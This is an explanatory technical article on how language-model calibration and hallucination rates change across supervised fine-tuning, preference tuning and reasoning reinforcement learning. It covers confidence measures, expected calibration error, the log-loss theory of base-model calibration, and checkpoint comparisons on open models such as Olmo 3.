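# Calibration loss and hallucination growth across supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reasoning reinforcement learning

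## The training stages and how calibration and hallucination are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers fit the network to an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it usually consists of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning.

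A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it holds at 70% confidence are right. Base models are usually calibrated, which follows from the pretraining loss. Calibration tends to be worse after post-training, mostly because the model becomes overconfident. Several reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, have also reportedly produced more false statements, or hallucinations, than the models they replaced. Researchers measure calibration and hallucination in different ways, and a training stage can change one without changing the other.

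### One question through the pipeline

In pretraining, the network learns to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. A question such as who was president of the United States in 2006 has no special status. When the name George W. Bush follows a phrase about the presidency in the training text, the name becomes more probable in similar places. The resulting model continues documents. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about the president in 2006. The output begins with the right name, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar.

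SFT keeps the next-token signal but trains on prompts with written answers, so the model learns to follow a question with a short reply and then stop. For the example question, the written answer would be a sentence naming Bush.

Preference tuning uses judgments of which of two answers to the same question is better. Both answers might state the same fact, one of them after a long preamble. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers fit a reward model to many such judgments, then train the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In DPO (direct preference optimization), they skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the judged pairs. In both methods, the data record which answer the judge preferred, not how likely either answer is to be true.

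In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and an automatic check marks them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes a common version called GRPO, in which the model produces 16 answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. A check for the example question could test whether the final answer contains Bush's name, but such questions are rare at this stage. The RLVR data that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released with *Tülu 3*, an open post-training recipe, consist of mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints. DeepSeek's rule-based rewards covered mathematics, code and logic. Any change RLVR makes to how a model answers trivia therefore comes mostly from training on other tasks.

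In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and saved models for every stage of an open model family. These show the following proportions for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Stage | Data | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens, then 150 billion more of selected text and long documents | The next token |
| SFT | 2.27 million prompts with written reasoning and answers | The next token of the written answer |
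| Preference tuning (DPO) | Answer pairs for a pool of 200,000 prompts | Which answer is better |
| RLVR | About 105,000 prompts | A score from a checker or a judge model |

The stage names describe the training less precisely than the table suggests. Olmo 3's developers included instruction data and reasoning traces late in pretraining to prepare the base model for post-training. They labeled the preference pairs by which model wrote each answer, without comparing the answers individually. The preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one came from a much weaker model in the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters. The RLVR stage also included general chat, which a language model graded.

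The order of stages varies too. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes a model's internal workings, lists the stages of Apertus 1.5 8B as SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, so preference tuning came after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT on a few thousand examples, reinforcement learning, more SFT, and more reinforcement learning, which added reward models fitted to preferences to the rule-based checks near the end. Comparing that model with its base version measures the combined effect of all these stages. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 each come with a checkpoint series, which is a set of saved models from one pipeline, one for each stage. The difference between neighbouring checkpoints is the effect of one stage, given everything that came before it. Olmo 3 also has a variant, RL-Zero, in which reinforcement learning starts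 directly from the base model without SFT, as it did in DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

Distilled models are easily mistaken for models trained with reinforcement learning. The smaller models that DeepSeek released under the R1 name write long chains of thought, but they never went through reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that DeepSeek made them by SFT, training those built on Qwen2.5 on about 800,000 samples it had curated with R1. Overconfidence in such a model is therefore evidence about the effect of imitating a reasoning model's text, but only weak evidence about what reinforcement learning would have done to the same network. Olmo 3 combines distillation with reinforcement learning. Its SFT checkpoint is a distilled model, trained on reasoning written largely by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and its final model adds preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

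### Three ways to read confidence

Token probability comes directly from the network's output. On a multiple-choice question, the confidence is the largest of the probabilities for the letters A to D at the answer position, after they are rescaled to add up to one. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found Anthropic's large base models well calibrated in this format, provided that the prompt listed the options before the model chose. Open questions are harder because an answer spans several tokens. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, multiply the token probabilities. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, take their geometric mean, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. For example, ten tokens at 0.9 each give a confidence of 0.35 by multiplication and 0.9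 by the geometric mean.

Neither formula accounts for paraphrase. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the French capital, but the model's probability is split between them. Measuring agreement among samples avoids this problem. This method randomly samples many answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use a second language model to reduce each output to a short answer. If seven out of ten outputs amount to "Paris", the confidence is 0.7.

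The remaining way to measure confidence is to prompt the model for an answer and a percentage, and take the percentage as its confidence. This works through any chat window because it requires no access to the network's internals. But the percentage is generated text, and it may not follow the token probabilities. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, noticed that their models favoured multiples of five.

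Terranova and colleagues also compared all three measures on 23 open models from five families, in base and instruction-tuned versions, using multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probability was the best calibrated, agreement came next, and stated numbers were the worst. Instruction tuning made token probability and agreement less well calibrated but improved the calibration of stated numbers. They attribute the improvement to format, since a model has to follow instructions to report a percentage properly. Whether post-training appears to help or harm a model's calibration can therefore depend on which measure is used.

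The evidence that the measures disagree is stronger than the evidence for how they rank. On a smaller set of questions without answer options, token probability no longer ranked first. It did slightly worse than hedging phrases such as "probably", which the researchers had converted into numbers.

### Expected calibration error

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *c*, the share of right answers among those held at *c* is exactly *c*. Real tests have too few answers at each exact level, so researchers sort them into groups of similar confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, weighted by size:

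$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *M* is the number of groups, and *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m*. accₘ is the share of that group's answers that are correct, and confₘ is their average confidence. Ten invented answers illustrate the calculation.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
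|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.19. For comparison, Huang and colleagues measured ECEs of 0.018 for the base Llama 3.1 8B and 0.262 for its instruction-tuned version on factual questions.

The absolute value bars in the formula remove the direction of the error, so ECE can stay the same when a model goes from underconfident to overconfident. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five instruction-tuned models fixed and measured the token probability of each answer twice, once after the bare question and once after the full prompt that had produced the answer. Average confidence was 0.149 with the bare question and 0.732 with the full prompt, but average ECE was almost the same, at 0.309 and 0.308. The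 models looked underconfident in nearly every setting with the bare question and overconfident in every setting with the full prompt.

To compute ECE, some researchers group answers into confidence ranges of equal width, and others, like Kadavath and colleagues, use groups of equal size. Kim and Kang compared the ECE of stated numbers with that of token probabilities. Changing how they estimated ECE moved the difference by at most 0.027, while changing the text before the answer moved it by 0.287. Any comparison of two training stages therefore needs to report the prompt alongside the score.

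ECE can also fall because accuracy rises, even if confidence stays the same. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and training raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%, its ECE drops from 0.35 to 0.15, though its wrong answers still have a confidence of 0.95. Ma and colleagues warn of this in reinforcement learning, where accuracy is supposed to rise, and add a version of ECE that counts only the groups whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. For the table above, it is 0.18. Huang and colleagues instead count high-confidence errors, which are wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, of which the table has one. This count is easy to interpret, but it depends heavily on how one computes confidence, since few long answers would reach 0.95 if one multiplied their token probabilities.

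### Ranking is not calibration

A user who wants to know which answers to double-check needs the right ones to have higher confidence than the wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Six of the ten answers above are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 15 of them, counting each tie as half, so the AUROC is 15/24, or 0.625.

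AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence, so it can miss a change in calibration. Suppose a model chooses between two options. The network produces a raw score for each, called a logit, and if the logits differ by *d*, the confidence in the favoured option is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Doubling every logit leaves the choices the same but raises a confidence of 0.6 to 0.69, 0.7 to 0.84, 0.8 to 0.94 and 0.9 to 0.99. If the model starts with 100 answers at each of these four levels and is perfectly calibrated, with 60, 70, 80 and 90 right, doubling the logits raises its ECE from 0 to 0.12. Its AUROC stays at 0.67 because the answers keep the same ranking.

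With more than two options, doubling the logits can change how questions rank by the probability of their top option. Suppose one question has options at 0.52 and 0.48, and another has a top option at 0.45 and five others at 0.11 each. Doubling the logits raises the first question's top option to 0.54 and the second's to 0.77, so the second question now ranks higher.

Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking either. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.75 and gets three quarters of them right has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

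Dividing the logits by a constant reverses this operation. This is called temperature scaling, and it is a standard correction for overconfidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probabilities after temperature scaling. Depending on the model, the ECE was 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for the scaled probabilities. The scaled probabilities did better partly because the researchers had fitted the scaling to accuracy. AUROC is better evidence because it depends on the order of the confidence scores, which scaling changes little. It was 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence and 0.63 to 0.75 for the scaled probabilities.

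### Right, wrong and abstained

In the narrow sense that a factual test can measure, hallucination means answering a question with a false claim. A model can also abstain, for instance by replying that it does not know. Each response is therefore right, wrong or an abstention, and no single percentage describes all three. Here are hypothetical results for three invented models on the same 100 questions.

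| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20% | 33% |
| B | 60 | 25 | 15 | 25% | 29% |
| C | 50 | 40 | 10 | 40% | 44% |

Model C is more accurate than A but hallucinates twice as often, because it attempts 30 more questions and gets some of them right but most of them wrong. OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 also gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Model B shows why the denominator matters. Its hallucination rate is higher than A's as a share of all questions, but lower as a share of the questions answered. A third option is to divide by the questions a model failed to get right, which measures how often it answers anyway when it has no right answer to give. B then looks far worse than A, at 63% against 33%.

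Calibration does not determine any of these numbers. A model that answers all 100 questions at 70% confidence and gets 70 right is perfectly calibrated, yet 30 of its answers are false. Another might decline 80 questions and answer 20 at 95% confidence, with 14 right. Its ECE is 0.25, which is bad, but it gives only six false answers. That ECE covers only the 20 answered questions, because a declined question has no answer to score. If a base model answers everything and its post-trained version abstains half the time, their ECEs are computed on different sets of questions.

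Calibration does affect the hallucination rate when a developer uses the model's confidence to decide which questions it answers. If the developer suppresses everything below 0.8 in the earlier example of 400 two-way answers, the calibrated model gives 200 answers, of which 30 are wrong. Doubling the logits leaves the model's choices unchanged but moves the answers that were at 0.7 above the threshold. The model then gives 300 answers, of which 60 are wrong, and the hallucination rate over all 400 questions rises from 7.5% to 15%.

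Models on their own do not abstain by such a clean rule. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, even the repaired token confidence predicted abstention with an R² of only 0.12 to 0.19 in the four models compared, where 1 would be perfect prediction. A training stage could therefore substantially change how often a model declines to answer without changing its calibration.

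## Why a base model's probabilities match its accuracy

Pretraining minimises log loss, also called cross-entropy. For each token of the training text, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is about 0.01 for a token given a probability of 0.99 and about 4.6 for one given 0.01.

Suppose the training text contains many questions with two possible answers, A and B, and the model cannot tell the questions apart. A is right for 60% of them. If the model gives A the probability *p*, its average loss is

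$$L(p) = -0.6\,\ln p - 0.4\,\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is −0.6/*p* + 0.4/(1 − *p*), which is zero only at *p* = 0.6.

| Probability given to A | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 |
| 0.7 | 0.696 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 |

If answer A is right 60% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 0.99 picks the right answer as often as one that gives it 0.6, but its average log loss is nearly three times as high. Statisticians call a loss proper if it is lowest on average when the reported probability equals the true frequency. Log loss and squared error are both proper.

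Each question has one right answer, so the figure of 60% depends on what the model can distinguish. If the model learns to separate the geography questions, where A might be right 90% of the time, the best probability changes for those questions and for the rest. A model can therefore be calibrated while knowing very little. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give the extreme case of a perfectly calibrated but useless model, which ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency in the text.

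### When a proper loss is enough

Minimising a proper loss does not guarantee calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. In its example, an event never happens when a variable *x* is below −1, happens half the time between −1 and 1, and always happens above 1. The S-shaped curve with the lowest loss rises smoothly through the middle region, so it gives probabilities well below and well above one half where the true probability is exactly one half.

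Logistic regression lacks a way to correct its own outputs. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs would lower its expected loss. If events given a probability of 0.7 happen 60% of the time, replacing every 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the average loss in those cases from 0.696 to 0.673. The loss of any miscalibrated predictor can be lowered in the same way. If the events happen 70% of the time, 0.7 is already the best value, because the loss is proper.

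A deep network could make such a replacement with a few more layers, so a network trained until no easy gains remain should end up close to calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument with a single adjustment. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every text whose probability exceeds a certain threshold by a factor *s*, then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. At *s* = 1, the size of the loss's slope equals the gap between the total probability the model gives those texts and their true share. Unless the gap is zero, a small change in *s* lowers the loss.

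These arguments concern the loss on new text, which can differ from the loss on the training data. Developers of older image classifiers trained them repeatedly on small datasets, and often continued after the loss on new images had begun to rise because accuracy was still improving. Many of those classifiers were badly overconfident. Language model developers use far more data and, as Nakkiran and colleagues note, watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises.

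Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether simple corrections to the output probabilities could improve 45 base models of 7 million to 72 billion parameters. They fitted corrections that used only these probabilities, not the text, and tested them on held-out web pages. No correction reduced the log loss by more than 0.34%, and for the largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, the best reduction was about 0.02%. For the most probable next token, ECE was between 0.004 and 0.016 in the 23 models where they measured it. A more sophisticated correction might gain more, so these results don't prove that the models are exactly calibrated.

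### From tokens to meanings

All of this applies to the next token, which is the whole answer only when the answer is a single letter. Pretraining doesn't directly reward calibration about the meanings of longer answers, but Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why it emerges anyway.

The first step is to group every possible answer text by meaning, as in the agreement measure, so that all ways of saying "Paris" count as one answer. The mathematics also works for any other grouping. The model's confidence is the total probability of the most probable group, which can be estimated by sampling.

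Now take all the questions on which the largest group has a total probability of *c*, and let *a* be the share of them on which that group is right. Multiply the probability of every text in the largest group by *e*^τ, where τ is a number near zero, and rescale. The average loss changes by

$$\Delta L(\tau) = \ln\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right) - a\,\tau$$

The slope at τ = 0 is *c* − *a*, the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the model is overconfident, a slightly negative τ lowers the loss. If *c* equals *a*, the loss is already at its minimum, because the curve bends upwards everywhere. For a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.6, the best adjustment multiplies the group's probabilities by about 0.64 before renormalising, which brings the confidence down to 0.6. The loss falls by 0.023, as in the two-answer case, however many wordings the group contains. Nakkiran and colleagues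 prove in general that a model is calibrated over the groups exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

They then assume that, after pretraining, no adjustment the network could easily learn would lower the loss further. Nobody has proved this for language models. The closest theorem they cite is about networks in general. Under that theorem, if small networks can express a set of adjustments, then those adjustments can barely improve a network that has the lowest loss among slightly larger networks. The assumption also has to hold on each test set separately, although pretraining minimises the loss over all the text at once.

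It remains to establish when the adjustment is easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make answers that mean Paris rarer, it has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that it must multiply each candidate token's probability by

$$1 + \left(e^{\tau} - 1\right) g$$

and rescale, where *g* is the probability that the answer will end up in the largest group if that token comes next. In the example, the opening token "Paris" has a *g* of 1, so its probability is multiplied by 0.64. "Rome" has a *g* of 0 and keeps its weight. "The" could begin either answer, and if its *g* is 0.7, the multiplier is 0.75.

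The proof shows that, given *g*, a small circuit added to the network could do the arithmetic. But the network must be able to compute *g*, and it needs its overall confidence *c* to choose the right τ. The theory's central condition is therefore that the model must be able to predict, before writing anything, how its answers will be distributed over meanings, though it does not need to identify the correct meaning.

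The full claim, that a base model meeting this condition will be calibrated, is a conjecture. The theorem about the circuit shows that a network could represent the adjustment, but not that training would find it. The theorem also uses *g* at every token, while the condition covers only the start of the answer.

The argument relies on log loss, so it also applies to SFT, which uses the same loss on written answers. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but does not rule it out.

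### Tests on open questions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, in base and instruction-tuned versions. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mainly competition problems), and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. OpenAI had selected the SimpleQA questions to be hard for its own models. Each prompt included five example questions with answers in the style the model was meant to use, either a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought.

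The study measured agreement among 50 responses to each question, for up to 10,000 questions per dataset, and counted the model as correct if its most common answer matched the reference. It scored calibration with a smoothed version of ECE, which avoids sharp boundaries between confidence levels.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four datasets when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Which of the two they used made little difference, as expected if calibration depends more on meaning than on wording. No other combination of model type and answer style was reliably calibrated, and the instruction-tuned models were typically overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) also found that instruction tuning harmed calibration in six recent open-weight models.

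Good calibration in base models is consistent with the theory, but also with other explanations. A more specific test is whether calibration fails where the model cannot predict its own answers. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. They sampled 50 responses to each GSM8K question, kept only the final answers, and trained an adapter to produce those answers immediately after the question. For chain-of-thought responses, the adapter had to predict the final answer without writing out the reasoning. The training did not use GSM8K's reference answers.

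They then measured how far each adapter's predictions were from the model's actual distribution of answers. Five Qwen2.5 base models and three answer styles gave 15 cases. Where the adapter predicted the distribution well, the original model was well calibrated. Prediction and calibration were both poor for chain of thought, and for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) when it answered in sentences. The small model's result is especially useful because it didn't involve chain of thought, which might harm calibration for some other reason. Still, 15 cases from one model family and one dataset are limited support for a general condition.

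Kadavath and colleagues had earlier trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and fine-tuned the model, with an extra output, to predict before answering what share would be correct. The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions, especially in larger models, but on other tasks, such as arithmetic and writing code, they were often poorly calibrated and mostly too low.

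### Chain of thought

When base models wrote out their reasoning, they became underconfident on both mathematics datasets. If 30 of a model's 50 solutions to a problem end in 42, and arithmetic errors spread the other 20 over different numbers, its confidence in that answer is 0.6. But on GSM8K, the most common answer was right close to 100% of the time, even when its lead was small.

The same models were calibrated on the same kinds of problems when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself is not the cause of the miscalibration. According to the theory, the difference arises because a model that needs several steps to solve a problem cannot predict its final answer at the first token, so it cannot adjust its probabilities there. Instruction-tuned models that wrote a chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

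Any comparison of calibration between a reasoning model and its base model depends on whether the base model writes a chain of thought or answers immediately. Suppose further training makes sampled answers agree more often without changing which answer is most common. If the base model writes a chain of thought, the training would at first seem to improve calibration, because it corrects underconfidence. If the base model answers immediately and starts out calibrated, the same increase in agreement would count as a loss of calibration.

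### Size and answer format

Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation between a base model's accuracy, which they used as a proxy for scale, and its calibration error when the answers were phrases or sentences. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. By contrast, Kadavath and colleagues tested base models of 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and found that calibration generally improved with size. It also improved when they put example questions in the prompt.

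The two results can both be true because they concern different measures. A lettered question requires a model to match each option to its label, which may be harder for a small model than writing the answer. Neither team tested this explanation. On ordinary web text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that increasing model size improved calibration only slightly. The ECE of the most probable token was 0.007 lower in Qwen2.5 14B than in the 0.5B version, with no clear change from 14B to 72B.

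Format can harm the calibration of large models too. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. The 52B model chose the new option too rarely, and even 20 examples in the prompt didn't fix this. The model was well calibrated when it judged whether a proposed answer was true or false, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. When it judged answers it had written itself, its probabilities stayed near 50% unless the prompt included examples.

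A model that is calibrated on short answers may still be miscalibrated over long passages. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's uncertainty over the text it generates with its log loss on human text. By this measure, base models were miscalibrated in continuations of up to 1,024 tokens. Calibration improved with model size, but more slowly for stories than for programming solutions.

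### Misconceptions and facts that cannot be learned

Log loss rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not the text is true. If 60% of the pages that discuss a question repeat a myth, the loss is lowest when the model gives the myth a probability of 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore exclude TruthfulQA, a set of questions built on common misconceptions, from their theory. They would not be surprised if base models were miscalibrated on it, but they did not test this. Kadavath and colleagues tested it with lettered options and found their large base models well calibrated, so questions about misconceptions do not always make base models miscalibrated. A speculative explanation is that text listing answer options may come largely from exams, where the marked answer is usually right.

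Even if the training text contained no errors, a calibrated base model would still state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their example, since no pattern connects a person's name to a date. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, the model can only spread its probability over the possible dates, and almost any date it produces will be wrong. To estimate how often such gaps occur, they use the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, an approach that goes back to Alan Turing. If this share is *s*, they prove that the rate of false answers is at least

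$$s - \delta$$

minus some terms that are small when there are many possible wrong answers and a lot of training data. Here δ is the miscalibration from their rescaling argument. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The bound also means that a model can avoid these errors only if δ is large. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates but is miscalibrated in their sense because it declines far more often than the training text does. Its ECE could still be low, because ECE covers only the answers the system gives.

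## Measuring each stage on released checkpoints

Finding which training stage makes a model overconfident requires measuring its calibration before and after each stage. Most published comparisons include only a base model and the finished instruct model (one trained to follow instructions) that the developer released with it.

### Base and instruct pairs

Huang and colleagues compared five pairs of models on 22,267 factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works, and 9,758 from TriviaQA. The models always chose the most probable next token, and a program marked an answer as right if it matched any recorded name of the correct person, place or thing. Confidence was again the geometric mean of the token probabilities, with a threshold of 0.95 for high-confidence errors.

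| Model | High-confidence errors, base → instruct | ECE, base → instruct | Accuracy, base → instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 0.097 → 0.378 | 52.3% → 41.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 0.042 → 0.400 | 45.9% → 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 0.018 → 0.262 | 55.3% → 45.6% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 0.017 → 0.264 | 57.7% → 47.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 0.066 → 0.371 | 51.0% → 43.4% |

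High-confidence errors were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed that 493 were false. About 68% of the errors persisted when the researchers sampled ten new answers to each question. Post-training worsened ranking as well as calibration. A score based on how much the sampled answers differed in meaning had an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51, hardly better than chance, in instruct models.

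Comparing a base checkpoint with its final post-trained version measures only the combined effect of SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, so it cannot show which stage changed calibration. In *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), for example, post-training made Qwen3 8B more accurate but less well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy rose from 77% to 83%, while ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.13.

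The largest set of model pairs comes from a study of agents, which call tools over many turns to complete a task. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 base models and their post-trained versions on three benchmarks, with up to 128 tries at each task. The post-trained models usually solved more tasks on the first try, but the base models often solved more within 128 tries. For Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the tasks divided as follows:

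| Outcome over 128 tries | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

One would expect this from sharpening, in which training moves probability towards the answers a model already favours. The model becomes reliable when its favoured approach works, but the alternatives become too rare to help when it fails. The "tax" in the title is the base model's gain from extra tries minus the post-trained model's gain. With 128 tries, it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

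The base and post-trained models ran under different conditions. The base models had an extra system prompt, and their tool calls were read more leniently, which together raised their success within 32 tries from 15% to 49% on one benchmark. The post-trained models used the standard setup because these changes made them worse. The developers have not fully disclosed their training recipes, and Oh and colleagues note that SFT and DPO, like reinforcement learning, can sharpen a model. Oh and colleagues also did not measure confidence. A model that fails 128 times may fail in a different way each time, which would not be a high-confidence error.

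### What one step contains

A series of checkpoints lets a researcher divide the total change in calibration and hallucination among the training stages. The researcher chooses a series in which each checkpoint continues from the previous one, and uses the same questions, prompt, sampling settings and marking rule for all of them. For each question, the researcher records the model's confidence and whether the answer was right, wrong or an abstention, then compares neighbouring checkpoints question by question.

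Even a careful comparison of this kind does not isolate the effect of a training objective. The difference between a DPO checkpoint and the SFT checkpoint before it depends on the DPO loss, but also on the answer pairs, the number of training steps and the starting model's earlier training. The same loss could give a different result with other answer pairs or another starting model.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 outputs per prompt from 13 of the Olmo 3 7B checkpoints on 15 tasks. They measured how far apart the outputs were in meaning, using a separate network that turns similar texts into similar vectors. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

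| Series | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out its reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct were trained with the same three methods in the same order. DPO had almost no effect on diversity in Think but a large effect in Instruct, partly because Think had little diversity left to lose. Think's SFT data came from two reasoning models, whereas Instruct's came from a wider range of sources.

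Measuring a stage from the wrong starting checkpoint can even reverse the sign of its effect. Olmo's developers started Instruct's SFT from Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. Think's SFT checkpoint had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity, and Instruct's had 62%. Instruct's SFT therefore raised diversity by 24 points, though the table's comparison with the base model makes it look like a 38-point loss.

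Diversity also doesn't measure calibration, because wrong answers contribute to it. Karouzos and colleagues checked how much of the loss in diversity remained when they compared only correct outputs. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, 38% remained, so most of the loss was a reduction in the variety of errors. On an instruction-following benchmark, 83% remained, so most of the loss was a narrowing of the correct answers.

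Comparing released checkpoints cannot separate the effect of a training objective from the effect of its data. That requires new training runs, such as those in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), which apply SFT, DPO and GRPO to one model with the same data.

### Prompt, length, temperature and accuracy

Several other differences between checkpoints can be mistaken for effects of training. The most obvious is the chat template, the set of markers around a user's message. Instruct models are trained with these markers, while base models usually receive plain text. Huang and colleagues therefore tested three instruct models with and without the template and counted high-confidence errors.

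| Model | Base, plain prompt | Instruct, chat template | Instruct, plain prompt | Share of the increase that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

They conclude that changes to the network's weights account for most of the overconfidence, but the counts support a weaker conclusion. Without the template, the instruct models still made 4 to 14 times as many high-confidence errors as the base models, so the weights probably matter. But dropping the template eliminated between half and 85% of the instruct models' additional errors relative to the base models.

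The plain prompts also differed, although the paper describes them as identical. The base models received an instruction and two example questions with answers, while the instruct models received only the question. Running the base models on the question alone would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the examples.

In a related test on Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer immediately by supplying an empty reasoning block. Accuracy fell, especially on harder problems. The diversity of the final answers did not recover, so the written reasoning was not what made them uniform.

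Answer length matters because a score of 0.95 per token corresponds to a probability of 0.86 for an exact three-token answer, 0.57 for eleven tokens and 0.12 for 41. Length can also lower the score, since a full sentence contains words that the model could easily have replaced. A model that only switches from answering with names to answering in full sentences may therefore seem to gain or lose confidence. Researchers can avoid this by requiring short answers or by measuring agreement in meaning.

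Measured agreement depends on the sampling temperature, because lower temperatures favour probable tokens more strongly. Suppose a question has two one-token answers, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. At a temperature of 1, the more probable answer makes up 70% of the samples, but at 0.6 it makes up 80%. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore look overconfident at 0.6. Using the same temperature for every checkpoint makes the comparison fairer, but only a temperature of 1 samples from the model's own probabilities.

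Finally, changes in accuracy affect ECE. In the Llama 3.1 pair, accuracy fell by 9.7 percentage points and ECE rose by 0.244. If the instruct model was overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its average confidence was about 0.72. The base model's average confidence must have been close to its accuracy of 0.55. On that assumption, lower accuracy explains about 0.10 of the rise in ECE, and higher confidence explains the rest.

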